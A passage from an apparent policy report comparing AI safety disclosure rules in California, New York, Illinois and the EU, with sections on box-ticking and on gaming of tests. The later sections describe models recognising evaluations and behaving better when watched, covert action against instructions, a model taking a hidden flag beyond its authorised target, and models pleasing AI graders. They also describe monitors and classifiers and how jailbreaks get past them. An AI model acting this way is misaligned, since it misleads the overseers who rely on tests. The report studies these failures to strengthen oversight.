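New York can fix this without new legislation. The Act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can add reporting or publication requirements, which the Act says could include requiring developers to send the office their frameworks. The office will also collect a "disclosure statement" from each large developer, but it covers only the company's identity, addresses, main owners and contacts.

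### Redactions and omissions

All three states let a developer redact what it publishes where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer decides what is necessary. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing the redacted information. It must also keep the full text for five years. The California and New York texts do not specify who may read the unredacted version.

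Unlike an omission, a redaction shows readers that something is missing and roughly why. If a developer summarises its filter as "we reduced the model's ability to assist cyberattacks", it has redacted nothing and does not have to explain what it left out. A developer may therefore have fewer redactions to justify if it discloses less.

### Illinois: someone who can read the unredacted version

Illinois uses California's term, "approaches", but also requires an annual audit by an independent third party. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it is the first state to do so. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety.

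The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

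This should make it harder for a developer to promise a mitigation and then skip it. But the Illinois Act requires the auditor to assess whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and how good its internal controls are, not how good its mitigations are. An auditor who finds that a developer faithfully followed a weak framework would have to report compliance. Haddon-Cave complained that auditors of military safety cases checked the process and ignored the substance, and the Act defines the auditor's job in much the same way.

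Illinois also wants the release summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". The format will help researchers compare developers, but it won't make vague claims easier to verify.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the start date of the Illinois law, but the framework and the audit become compulsory a year later. During 2027 a developer must therefore summarise risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require, though most such developers will already have one for California. The penalties match New York's, and the Illinois General Assembly added failure to commission the audit to the list of violations.

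### The EU Code: a description for the regulator

The Code asks for two main documents. The framework needs only a "high-level description" of the company's measures. The Model Report covers a particular model, and the company gives it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Under Measure 7.3, the Model Report must describe:

- all the safety mitigations the company has implemented
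- how they fulfil the requirements of Measure 5.1
- their limitations

Measure 5.1 requires mitigations to be "appropriate", which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" given how the company releases the model. The Code mentions two kinds of pressure, jailbreaking (wording requests to get round a model's refusals) and fine-tuning (training the model further to undo its safeguards). The measure gives eight examples of mitigations, starting with filtering training data, and leaves the choice to the company.

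A bare description is not enough, just as it is not enough under the American duty to describe emission-control software. A developer that writes only "we filter training data" has not explained why the filter will withstand an attack. The request for limitations also has no equivalent in the three state laws. Because the Model Report must list every safety mitigation, an AI Office official can tell if one they expected is missing.

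The required amount of detail is less clear. Measure 7.3 calls for "a description" of the mitigations. Measure 10.1 calls for "a detailed description", but only in records that the company keeps for ten years and gives to the AI Office on request. A company could therefore send a short description and provide the detailed one only if the AI Office asks for it. Smaller companies may also shorten their reports.

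The company has less room to shorten the evidence that accompanies the description. It must provide all test results relevant to understanding the model's risks, explain how it ran and scored each test, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each one. It must also justify in detail why the remaining risk is acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. If one of those conditions arises, it must update the report.

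The Model Report is close to an offshore safety case, but the AI Office does not have to accept it before the model is released. Under the EU Code, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable and may then release the model. The AI Office receives the report by the release date, or up to 15 business days later if the developer has provided an interim report and the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith. AI Office staff will therefore usually raise any challenge after release.

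The AI Office receives an unredacted Model Report unless national security law requires redactions. The company publishes a summarised version only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. That version needs only high-level descriptions of the mitigations, and the company may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would make a mitigation less effective.

The EU can also impose much larger fines. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.01 per cent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue. The AI Act's limit is 3 per cent, or $300 million for the same company. The Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act itself, so it would not be enough to show that a signatory departed from the Code.

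### Which type of rule each one is

All four texts are mainly management-based, and the state laws contain no performance-based requirement for mitigations. The Code comes closer to one by requiring mitigations to be robust against attack, but it does not specify how many attacks a mitigation must withstand. It is more prescriptive about protecting models from theft, listing security measures but letting a company substitute others that achieve the same objectives, much as HSE's code does for lifeboats.

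California nearly adopted a general duty in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent those models from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and barred developers from releasing a model that posed such a risk. It also included a prescriptive rule, that developers be able to shut a model down completely, and required them to write a safety protocol. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting among other things that it singled out models for their size and cost instead of how people would use them.

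Governor Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 mentions care only in its opening findings, which say that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". New York's findings contain the same phrase, but neither law requires due care. SB 1047 would have let a court ask whether a developer's mitigation was good enough. Under SB 53, a court can ask only whether the developer did what it said and described it truthfully.

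### One mitigation under all four texts

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it would publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who downloads the weights can run and alter the model. Baptista (2026) explains in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* that this leaves the developer less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards, so the developer has to build mitigations into the model before release.

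Moonshot had noticed that the model became better at hacking as the company scaled up its later training. According to the company's account, summarised in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns from rewards for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

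Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the filter. Each had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, given the source code, a short hint and three attempts. The unfiltered version solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released one 81 per cent. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 per cent. Without the filter, the score would therefore have risen by 57.2 percentage points, and the filter prevented about a sixth of that rise.

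Moonshot's description was unusually detailed for a voluntary one. But none of these three accounts of it reports how the company identified the material it removed, how much it removed, or whether someone could restore the skill by training the downloaded model on hacking data.

A hypothetical developer covered by all four texts might have taken the same measure. This example does not depend on whether Moonshot itself meets the laws' thresholds or has signed the Code.

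| Fact about the measure | California | New York | Illinois | EU Model Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer filtered the training data | Only if its framework called for this | Only if its framework called for this | Only if its framework called for this | Required |
| It filtered at two stages of training | Could be left out | Could be left out, unless part of its usual procedure | Could be left out in public; the auditor may see it | Probably required |
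| How it recognised the material | Could be left out | Could be left out, unless part of its usual procedure | Could be left out in public; the auditor may see it | Could be left out until the AI Office asks |
| The released model scored 81 per cent | A summary of the result; the figure could be left out | As in California | As in California | Required, with the test method and samples |
| The unfiltered version scored 90.5 per cent | Could be left out | Could be left out | Could be left out in public; the auditor may see it | Probably required, as a relevant test result |
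| Whether further training could restore the skill | Could be left out | Could be left out | Could be left out | Required, as part of robustness and limitations |

Even the entries for the three states may overstate what their laws require. Their definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. It does not cover expert help to a human hacker, although it covers such help with biological and other weapons. A developer could argue that a test of whether a model can write exploits measures only help to humans, so the law does not cover it and the developer can leave out every row. Others could respond that a model able to write exploits could also attack on its own. The EU Code avoids this dispute because it lists offensive cyber capability as a risk that signatories must always assess.

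If the developer does report the measure, the ban on misleading statements limits what it can claim. It could not safely claim to have removed the model's hacking ability when the model still solves four tasks in five. It could truthfully write that it had "reduced the model's offensive cyber capability before release", but that would be true whether the filter cut the score to 81 per cent or to 10 per cent.

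The Code would also require the developer to justify its decision to release in a Model Report. Moonshot says it aims to avoid publishing weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it argues that closed models already available are better at hacking. It would have to explain why the availability of those models makes the risk of its own release acceptable. The AI Office could object that companies with closed models can monitor users and cut them off, which nobody can do with downloaded weights. Maier points out that outsiders cannot check the comparison because it relies on Moonshot's internal test. The AI Office would receive the test method and sample outputs and could ask for more.

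None of the texts requires a developer to train an unfiltered version of its model for comparison, and without one nobody could tell how much the filter achieved. Under the Code, signatories should give some independent evaluators access to the version of a model with the fewest safety mitigations, so that they can study its risks after release. If an unfiltered version exists, these evaluators may be able to repeat the comparison themselves. Members of the public who rely on the summary published under the Code might learn only that the developer had filtered its training data, which is less than Moonshot chose to publish.

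## Box-ticking in AI disclosures

The most detailed AI safety documents of 2026 record real work, including test results that count against the company's own product. Other developers disclose almost nothing about their mitigations, so outsiders cannot tell whether any work took place. Box-ticking is hard to detect from the text alone, because a company can accurately describe a safeguard that barely works.

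### What three developers disclose about biological misuse

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes that model's biology safeguards at length, and Anthropic described its own filter in its August post about Fable 5. xAI has the weakest record of the three, though the evidence on it is second-hand. *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), found that xAI shared no information about the risks of its models or the steps it takes to reduce them. That finding dates from December 2025 and concerns Grok 3, so it does not cover anything xAI has published since.

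| | Anthropic on Fable 5, August 2026 | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | xAI on Grok 3, as assessed in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the mitigation is | Classifiers that pass blocked requests to a less capable model, Opus 5 | Refusal training, a two-stage monitor, action against suspicious accounts, and wider access for vetted organisations | Nothing |
| How the company built it | New rules with comments from experts, then new training data, retraining and checks | The kinds of training data, and separate training for the model and the monitor | Nothing |
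| How well it works | About 85 per cent fewer fallbacks, while the filter still generally caught harmful content | Safe responses to 99.8 per cent of the most dangerous prompts in its own test; 82.9 per cent refused in an outside one | Nothing |
| Where it fails | It blocks some legitimate research | It refuses slightly more harmless requests than the previous model, and some jailbreaks probably exist | Nothing |

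OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous biology requests, using synthetic examples, real conversations and mixtures of the two. It trained the monitor separately "to decorrelate our safeguards", so that a prompt that gets past the model is less likely to get past the monitor. If the model misses 2 per cent of dangerous prompts and the monitor misses 5 per cent, 0.1 per cent get past both when the misses are independent, but 2 per cent get past both when the monitor misses every prompt that the model misses.

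The monitor's first stage is a fast classifier that flags conversations about sensitive topics. A slower model, trained to reason about safety, then classifies responses by the kind of threat they pose and blocks the high-risk ones. This description gives an expert enough detail to ask useful questions, such as how often the fast classifier misses conversations in which the slower model would have blocked a response. An expert could not reproduce the safeguard from it, though, because OpenAI names the kinds of training data without giving quantities.

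Anthropic's documents vary in how much detail they give. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's August post explained how it changed the filter, which still bars dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Three months later, the introduction to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) stated that Fable has "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards" and that these allow the company to offer the model to everyone. A customer who reads only that sentence learns that Anthropic is satisfied with the safeguards but doesn't learn the reasons.

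### One safeguard, two scores

OpenAI reports two refusal rates for Astra. In OpenAI's own test of the model without its monitor, the rate was 99.8 per cent. SecureBio tested the model with its safeguards on and found that it refused 82.9 per cent of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse. Adding a monitor should raise the refusal rate, so the 17-percentage-point gap probably comes from differences between the tests.

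OpenAI took its prompts from synthetic data, attacks by its own testers and real use, and judged the answers by its own policy. SecureBio wrote its own prompts and counted a request as refused if the system blocked it or if a panel of AI models judged that the answer had no real substance. OpenAI may allow some requests that SecureBio would prefer it to refuse. SecureBio has also noted that the answers it counts as failures vary a good deal in how dangerous they are.

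Astra is safer than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both tests. Sol scored 94.3 per cent on OpenAI's test and 66.2 per cent on SecureBio's. But Astra also answered a smaller share of harmless requests, down from 98.9 to 97.8 per cent in OpenAI's test and from 99 to 95.3 per cent in SecureBio's. An outcome statement that quoted only the 99.8 per cent would be true, but far more reassuring than the results of the two tests together.

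### Signs of work and signs of padding

OpenAI included SecureBio's less flattering figure in its system card and disclosed there that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. It later corrected health scores that came from a misconfigured test. A company that only wanted to fill in the headings would have little reason to disclose any of this. Such admissions are better evidence of real work than reassurances are, though a company can still choose to admit the faults that do it the least harm.

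OpenAI published its next card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) quotes several biology tests he had not seen before. For one, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to predict which hypotheses the experiments would support. Using private results meant that the model could not have found the answers in its training data, but a developer could satisfy a list of topics without taking this step.

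The same card also has padding, according to one experienced reader. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, skipped many passages that he thought had to be there "in case something goes wrong" but contained nothing unexpected. He did note one important admission, that OpenAI had found the models had become easier to jailbreak and then changed when they refuse high-risk requests. The results on biological abilities alone fill about 16 pages, and readers can miss an important fault in a document of that size, as the Nimrod Review found with military safety cases.

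A checklist encourages padding. If a law lists ten topics, the safest way to comply is to write a section named after each one. An official can confirm in minutes that all ten sections are present, but judging whether they contain anything useful takes expertise and much more time. The company's lawyers know this, so they have a reason to care more about the headings than the text beneath them.

A section that borrows its headings from a company's framework can still be informative. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ranks dangerous abilities at levels such as "High" and "Critical", and the GPT-6.2 card sorts its main biology tests under the same two labels. This helps readers check the company's decision against its own thresholds.

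Anthropic used a different structure for much of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. It set out its argument on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, as a series of numbered claims, much as an engineer would in a safety case. A writer has to defend a heading that makes a claim, which is not true of a heading such as "Mitigations". Some of the claims are modest. For example, Anthropic judges it only "somewhat likely" that its measures would prevent a catastrophe if a model had a pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed.

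### What the indices reward

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, one of two independent indices that grade AI developers, gives a developer one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses. In principle, a company could score well by candidly describing poor safeguards. The average score fell from 58 in the previous edition to 40 in the December 2025 edition, according to Stanford University. xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14, among the lowest scores in the index's history.

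A company's willingness to take part may have affected its score, because companies that fill in their own reports can supply information that outsiders would not find. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted their own reports, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. The researchers wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

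The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also tries to measure safety. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked a panel of experts to grade nine companies in six areas. The table gives the July 2026 results, with averages on the American grading scale, where a C is worth 2 points and an F is worth 0.

| Area | Indicators | Best grade | Companies with an F | Average |
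|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | 0 | 1.6 |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | 2 | 1.3 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | 2 | 1.2 |
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | 4 | 1.0 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | 4 | 1.0 |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | 6 | 0.4 |

The companies did best at sharing information and worst at existential safety, which concerns threats to humanity. An index that graded only disclosure would have missed this gap. The experts gave companies credit for what they did as well as what they wrote. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI came first in risk assessment because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with more varied outside testers.

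The areas are not fully separate, though, because reviewers can credit only the practices they know about, so a company that publishes more gives them more to grade in every area. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) lists overall scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, with failing grades for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. It warns that these scores do not certify how safely any particular model behaves in use.

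### Why a binding promise tends to be vague

Since California can enforce whatever a company promises in its framework, a precise promise is riskier than a vague one. Suppose a company promises to give outside testers at least 14 days with every model before release. It plans 20 releases, and each has a 5 per cent chance of running late and cutting the testing short. The chance of breaking the promise at least once is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. A promise of "appropriate external testing" would avoid most of that risk.

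The fine is only a small part of this incentive. In the example, the company would expect one breach in 20 releases and pay at most $1 million for it under California's law. Few companies large enough to be covered by the law would change their drafting to save that much. They probably worry more about bad publicity and private lawsuits.

A company can also simply drop an inconvenient promise, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes with commitments to pause. Customers, employees and the press put some pressure on companies to give detail, because they notice when one discloses much less than its rivals. But that pressure seems to weaken once a company is no longer far behind. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and found that all five landed in the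 middle of the ranking. It attributes this to large companies wanting to avoid a very low rank but having little reason to aim for a high one.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute in early 2026 shows what happens when a promise is precise in one part and unclear in another. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and for the first time treated a launch as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the model's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached that level.

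Fortune (2026) reported on 10 February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating California's law. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

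OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify the point in the system card, where it wrote that the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for a long time. Even on that reading, someone has to decide how much autonomy is enough. OpenAI introduced the model as capable of "long-running tasks", which may or may not meet the condition.

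The complaint partly supports the theory about vague promises. The Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had tied named safeguards to a named level. If the framework had promised "safeguards suited to the risk", there would have been no specific measure to look for. The unclear part of the sentence gave OpenAI its defence. This doesn't prove that OpenAI wrote the sentence badly on purpose, since careless drafting would have had the same effect.

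The dispute also shows a drawback of precision that the theory leaves out. OpenAI exposed itself to the complaint by cautiously rating the model "High" without being sure. If it had waited for firm evidence, the duty would not have applied on either reading. A framework that attaches duties to a threshold therefore gives the company a reason to delay announcing that a model has crossed it, and that delay could do more damage than vague wording.

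By September, OpenAI was describing safeguards against misalignment in some detail. It monitors GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding the user's instructions, and it can pause the conversation. The model's card also lists the monitor's gaps: it does not cover one of OpenAI's programming interfaces, it can't automatically pause some requests in another, and it may not intervene until after a harmful action. Readers could learn from the card whether OpenAI had this kind of safeguard and where it stopped, which the Midas Project had to infer in February from what was missing.

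### The case for a standard form

A standard list of headings encourages padding, but it also makes omissions easier to see. If every developer writes in its own format, a reader may not notice that one of them never mentions biological weapons, whereas a form with a line for that risk would show a blank. xAI's score of 14 is informative because readers can see which of the 100 questions xAI left unanswered when other companies had answered them.

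An earlier edition of the transparency index shows that a fixed set of questions can also lead developers to disclose new information. Participating developers disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. For 96 of the 100 indicators, at least one developer scored a point. This is evidence against the claim that such disclosure is generally impossible, though a particular company may have its own reasons for secrecy.

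Repeating the same measurements also helps readers compare models. OpenAI's card for Astra reports three biology measures for each of three successive models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower for safety on the most dangerous prompts than the model before it, at 94.3 per cent against 95.8. A company that reported only its newest model could have avoided drawing attention to that decline.

But a form cannot make results comparable if the tests differ. OpenAI warns readers not to compare its scores with those in older cards, because it keeps changing its test questions and grading. Comparing companies is harder still. Anthropic reported how much less often its filter triggered a fallback, while OpenAI reported the share of responses that were safe. Nobody can tell from those two numbers which company has the better safeguard. For a fair comparison, both would have to report how many dangerous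 requests got through and how many harmless ones were blocked, using the same set of prompts.

### Whether a described method is harder to fake

A pre-release test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows how much an accurate outcome statement can leave out. Companies that make custom DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences. One of SecureBio's tests measures whether an AI model can help someone evade that screening, and whether it refuses to. OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of the model on 26 October 2026, including one with the biology classifiers switched off.

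According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), every version with the full safeguards refused every request. With the classifiers off, the early version refused only 2.1 per cent of requests, whereas previous models in the same condition had refused them all. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without classifiers, and launched the model on 17 November.

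If OpenAI had stated that "the product refuses all such requests", that would have been true of this test both before and after the repair. Yet before the repair, the model would have refused only about one in 48 requests from someone who got past the classifiers. The model's own refusals matter because, as SecureBio points out, attackers may get past classifiers by jailbreaking, and a developer may switch classifiers off for vetted users.

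A method description alone would not have exposed the fault either. OpenAI could truthfully have written that it had trained the model to refuse dangerous biology requests, but the training had evidently not worked on this task, and nobody could have known that without a measurement. The description is useful because a tester can learn from it that there are two layers, and that each needs to be tested with the other switched off. OpenAI also had to give SecureBio access to a version that the public could not use.

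A specific method description is harder to fake than an outcome statement, mainly because it contains more claims that someone could prove false. A company that invents a method has to make the details agree with what its engineers know and what outside testers can measure. A general description lacks this advantage. For instance, OpenAI's statement that Astra's safety training "includes adversarial training" could go into the next card unchanged whether or not the training had worked.

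Leaving information out is still easier than making it up. Fiat Chrysler, for example, omitted eight devices from its applications. A developer that tests only the complete product will have no separate figure for the model's own refusals, so it can describe both layers honestly without revealing that one has failed.

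## Gaming of AI tests and thresholds

A developer can publish an accurate test result that still misleads readers. The score may depend on settings that the developer leaves out, or the model may have detected that it was being tested. The developer may have moved the threshold that the score is supposed to meet. Some of these cases are gaming and others are honest, but a reader who sees only the result cannot tell which.

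### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 tests AI models on simple two-dimensional games without telling them the rules or the goal. Its organiser, ARC Prize, scores a model by how many actions it needs compared with people. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also reports that the perfect score required a special setup.

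The difference comes from the harness, the software around a model that controls what information it receives and retains. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how the harness affected an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. Sol still had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but the harness deleted the oldest part of this record once it passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

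In September 2026 ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, in both harnesses. It also varied the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The table gives the scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
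| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both columns are useful. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, while the adapted one is closer to what OpenAI's customers use. But the introduction to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9 per cent score without naming the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that ARC Prize had published both figures on the day of the launch. A reader who compared 99.9 per cent with Sol's official score of 7.8 per cent would credit the model with some improvement that came from the harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard harness.

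A company wants the setup that brings out a model's best performance when it advertises the model, but it may prefer a weaker setup when it tests whether the model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. ARC-AGI-3 measures puzzle-solving, but results on a test of hacking ability could depend on the harness in the same way. Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards for any model that solves more than half of a set of hacking tasks, and the results match the medium row of the table. The company could truthfully report that its model solved 38.6 per cent of the tasks with the standard harness, which is below the threshold, while a criminal using the adapted harness would have a model that solves 98.4 per cent.

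### Which version of the product

A dispute about election information shows that the test setup also matters for safeguards. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR (2026) reported on a test of seven chatbots for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14 per cent of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date, and for Anthropic's Claude the figure was one in three. Anthropic responded that some of its safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which other companies use to build Claude into their products. The non-profit said it had found comparable results on the web version. If the results were comparable, the interface explains little of the error rate.

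Two companies had offered this explanation after an earlier test. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that they said the election safeguards had not appeared because the testers used developer interfaces. Anthropic said then that its safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first, and that it hoped to improve the developer version later. The explanation is a reasonable defence of the chatbot. But a voter who asks a question in another company's app may be using the developer version without knowing it, so voters can still encounter errors found there.

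Anthropic had published a more favourable result from its own testing earlier in 2026. Its *Election safeguards update* reports that two models searched the web 92 and 95 per cent of the time when given more than 600 variations of questions about the midterm elections. The company concluded that it was consistently directing users to up-to-date information. But a model that searches can still give a wrong answer, because it may find an old page or misread a new one. Both results could be right, since Anthropic measured searches and the non-profit measured errors.

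### When the model recognises the test

A model can often tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation about 83 per cent of the time. People would do so about 92 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

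A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted. Anthropic reported in its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model said it suspected a test in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit. The true rate may be higher, since a model can suspect a test without saying so. In some experiments, the model misbehaved more often when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with that suspicion.

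Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a joint project of OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research. They trained OpenAI's model o3 not to act covertly against its instructions, and the rate of covert behaviour across their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. The trained model also reasoned more often about being tested. The team found evidence that this awareness reduced covert behaviour, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use. A report that gave only the two percentages would be accurate, but readers would probably attribute the whole reduction to a change in the model's conduct.

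The distortion could be large. Suppose a model exceeds its instructions in 10 per cent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80 per cent of tests. The measured rate will be 2 per cent, a fifth of the real one. A record of zero failures is even weaker evidence. If a model passes 300 tests but recognised 270 of them, only the other 30 provide evidence of its ordinary behaviour. By the rule of three, those 30 passes show only that its failure rate is probably below about 10 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent if all 300 had counted.

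When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported results from a modified version of a hacking test called ExploitGym. The company had taken some of the hardest problems and hidden a second "flag", the text a hacker captures to prove success, in the software that runs the test. A model that took this flag had gone beyond its authorised target. Sol took it 48 per cent of the time when run without the finished product's safeguards, and Astra never took it. OpenAI did not specify in that comparison whether Astra also ran without those safeguards.

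*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions whether the result shows that Astra is better behaved, partly because the model may have recognised the trap. Its author "cannot rule out" that Astra only appears to be aligned. This doubt is a reason to want more evidence, but it does not establish that Astra deceived anyone. Another commentary, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, asks what OpenAI means by "aligned" when it calls Astra the most aligned model available.

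How aligned a model appears can vary a good deal with the measure. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which Mowshowitz quotes, gave GPT-6.2 Astra 37.6 per cent for alignment on GDPx, a test of professional work. This was four times the previous best. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, where the model asked permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Mowshowitz nevertheless considers it "pretty misaligned", and warns that it is very good at doing what an AI grader will reward, which may differ from what the user wanted. A model that does this would tend to do better on graded tests than in ordinary work, even if it never detected that it was being tested.

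### How this differs from Volkswagen

Volkswagen's engineers designed their software to deceive the regulator, but an AI model can recognise a test without being programmed to. It may learn what tests look like from descriptions in its training data, or from training tasks that resemble them. A developer can therefore publish a misleading score in good faith, and investigators would find no plan to cheat in its records.

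This makes the problem harder to fix with a ban like the one on defeat devices, which the English court identified partly by their purpose. An AI developer cannot point to the part of its model that recognises tests in the way an engineer can point to a timer in a car's software. The developer can only estimate how often the model recognises a test and how much that changes its behaviour.

If a developer finds that its model behaves worse when the model does not suspect a test, but publishes only the better score, it knowingly leaves readers with a false impression. California's ban on misleading statements might then apply, because the developer would have difficulty claiming the good-faith exemption.

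### Thresholds that move

A developer can also report that a model "meets our safety requirements" after changing the requirements. The three leading American developers have all revised their frameworks since the start of 2025, and each gave reasons.

In the second version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published on 4 February 2025, Google DeepMind recommended some mitigations for the whole industry and stated that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It reasoned that some protections do little for society if only one company provides them. For example, securing one model against theft achieves less if thieves can steal an equally dangerous one elsewhere.

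On 15 April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to let it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. It also stopped setting thresholds for persuasion, arguing that it could handle persuasion better through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

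Anthropic went further, replacing its 2023 promise to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026, instead separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company explained that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had acted slowly, and that one company could not achieve the strongest protections by itself. It also argued that the world could become less safe if it stopped while less careful competitors continued. The new policy added regular risk reports, such as the one Anthropic published in August.

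Some revisions added commitments. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI dropped its threshold for persuasion. The companies faced similar evidence but drew opposite conclusions about whether the risk needed a threshold, which shows how much discretion a company has.

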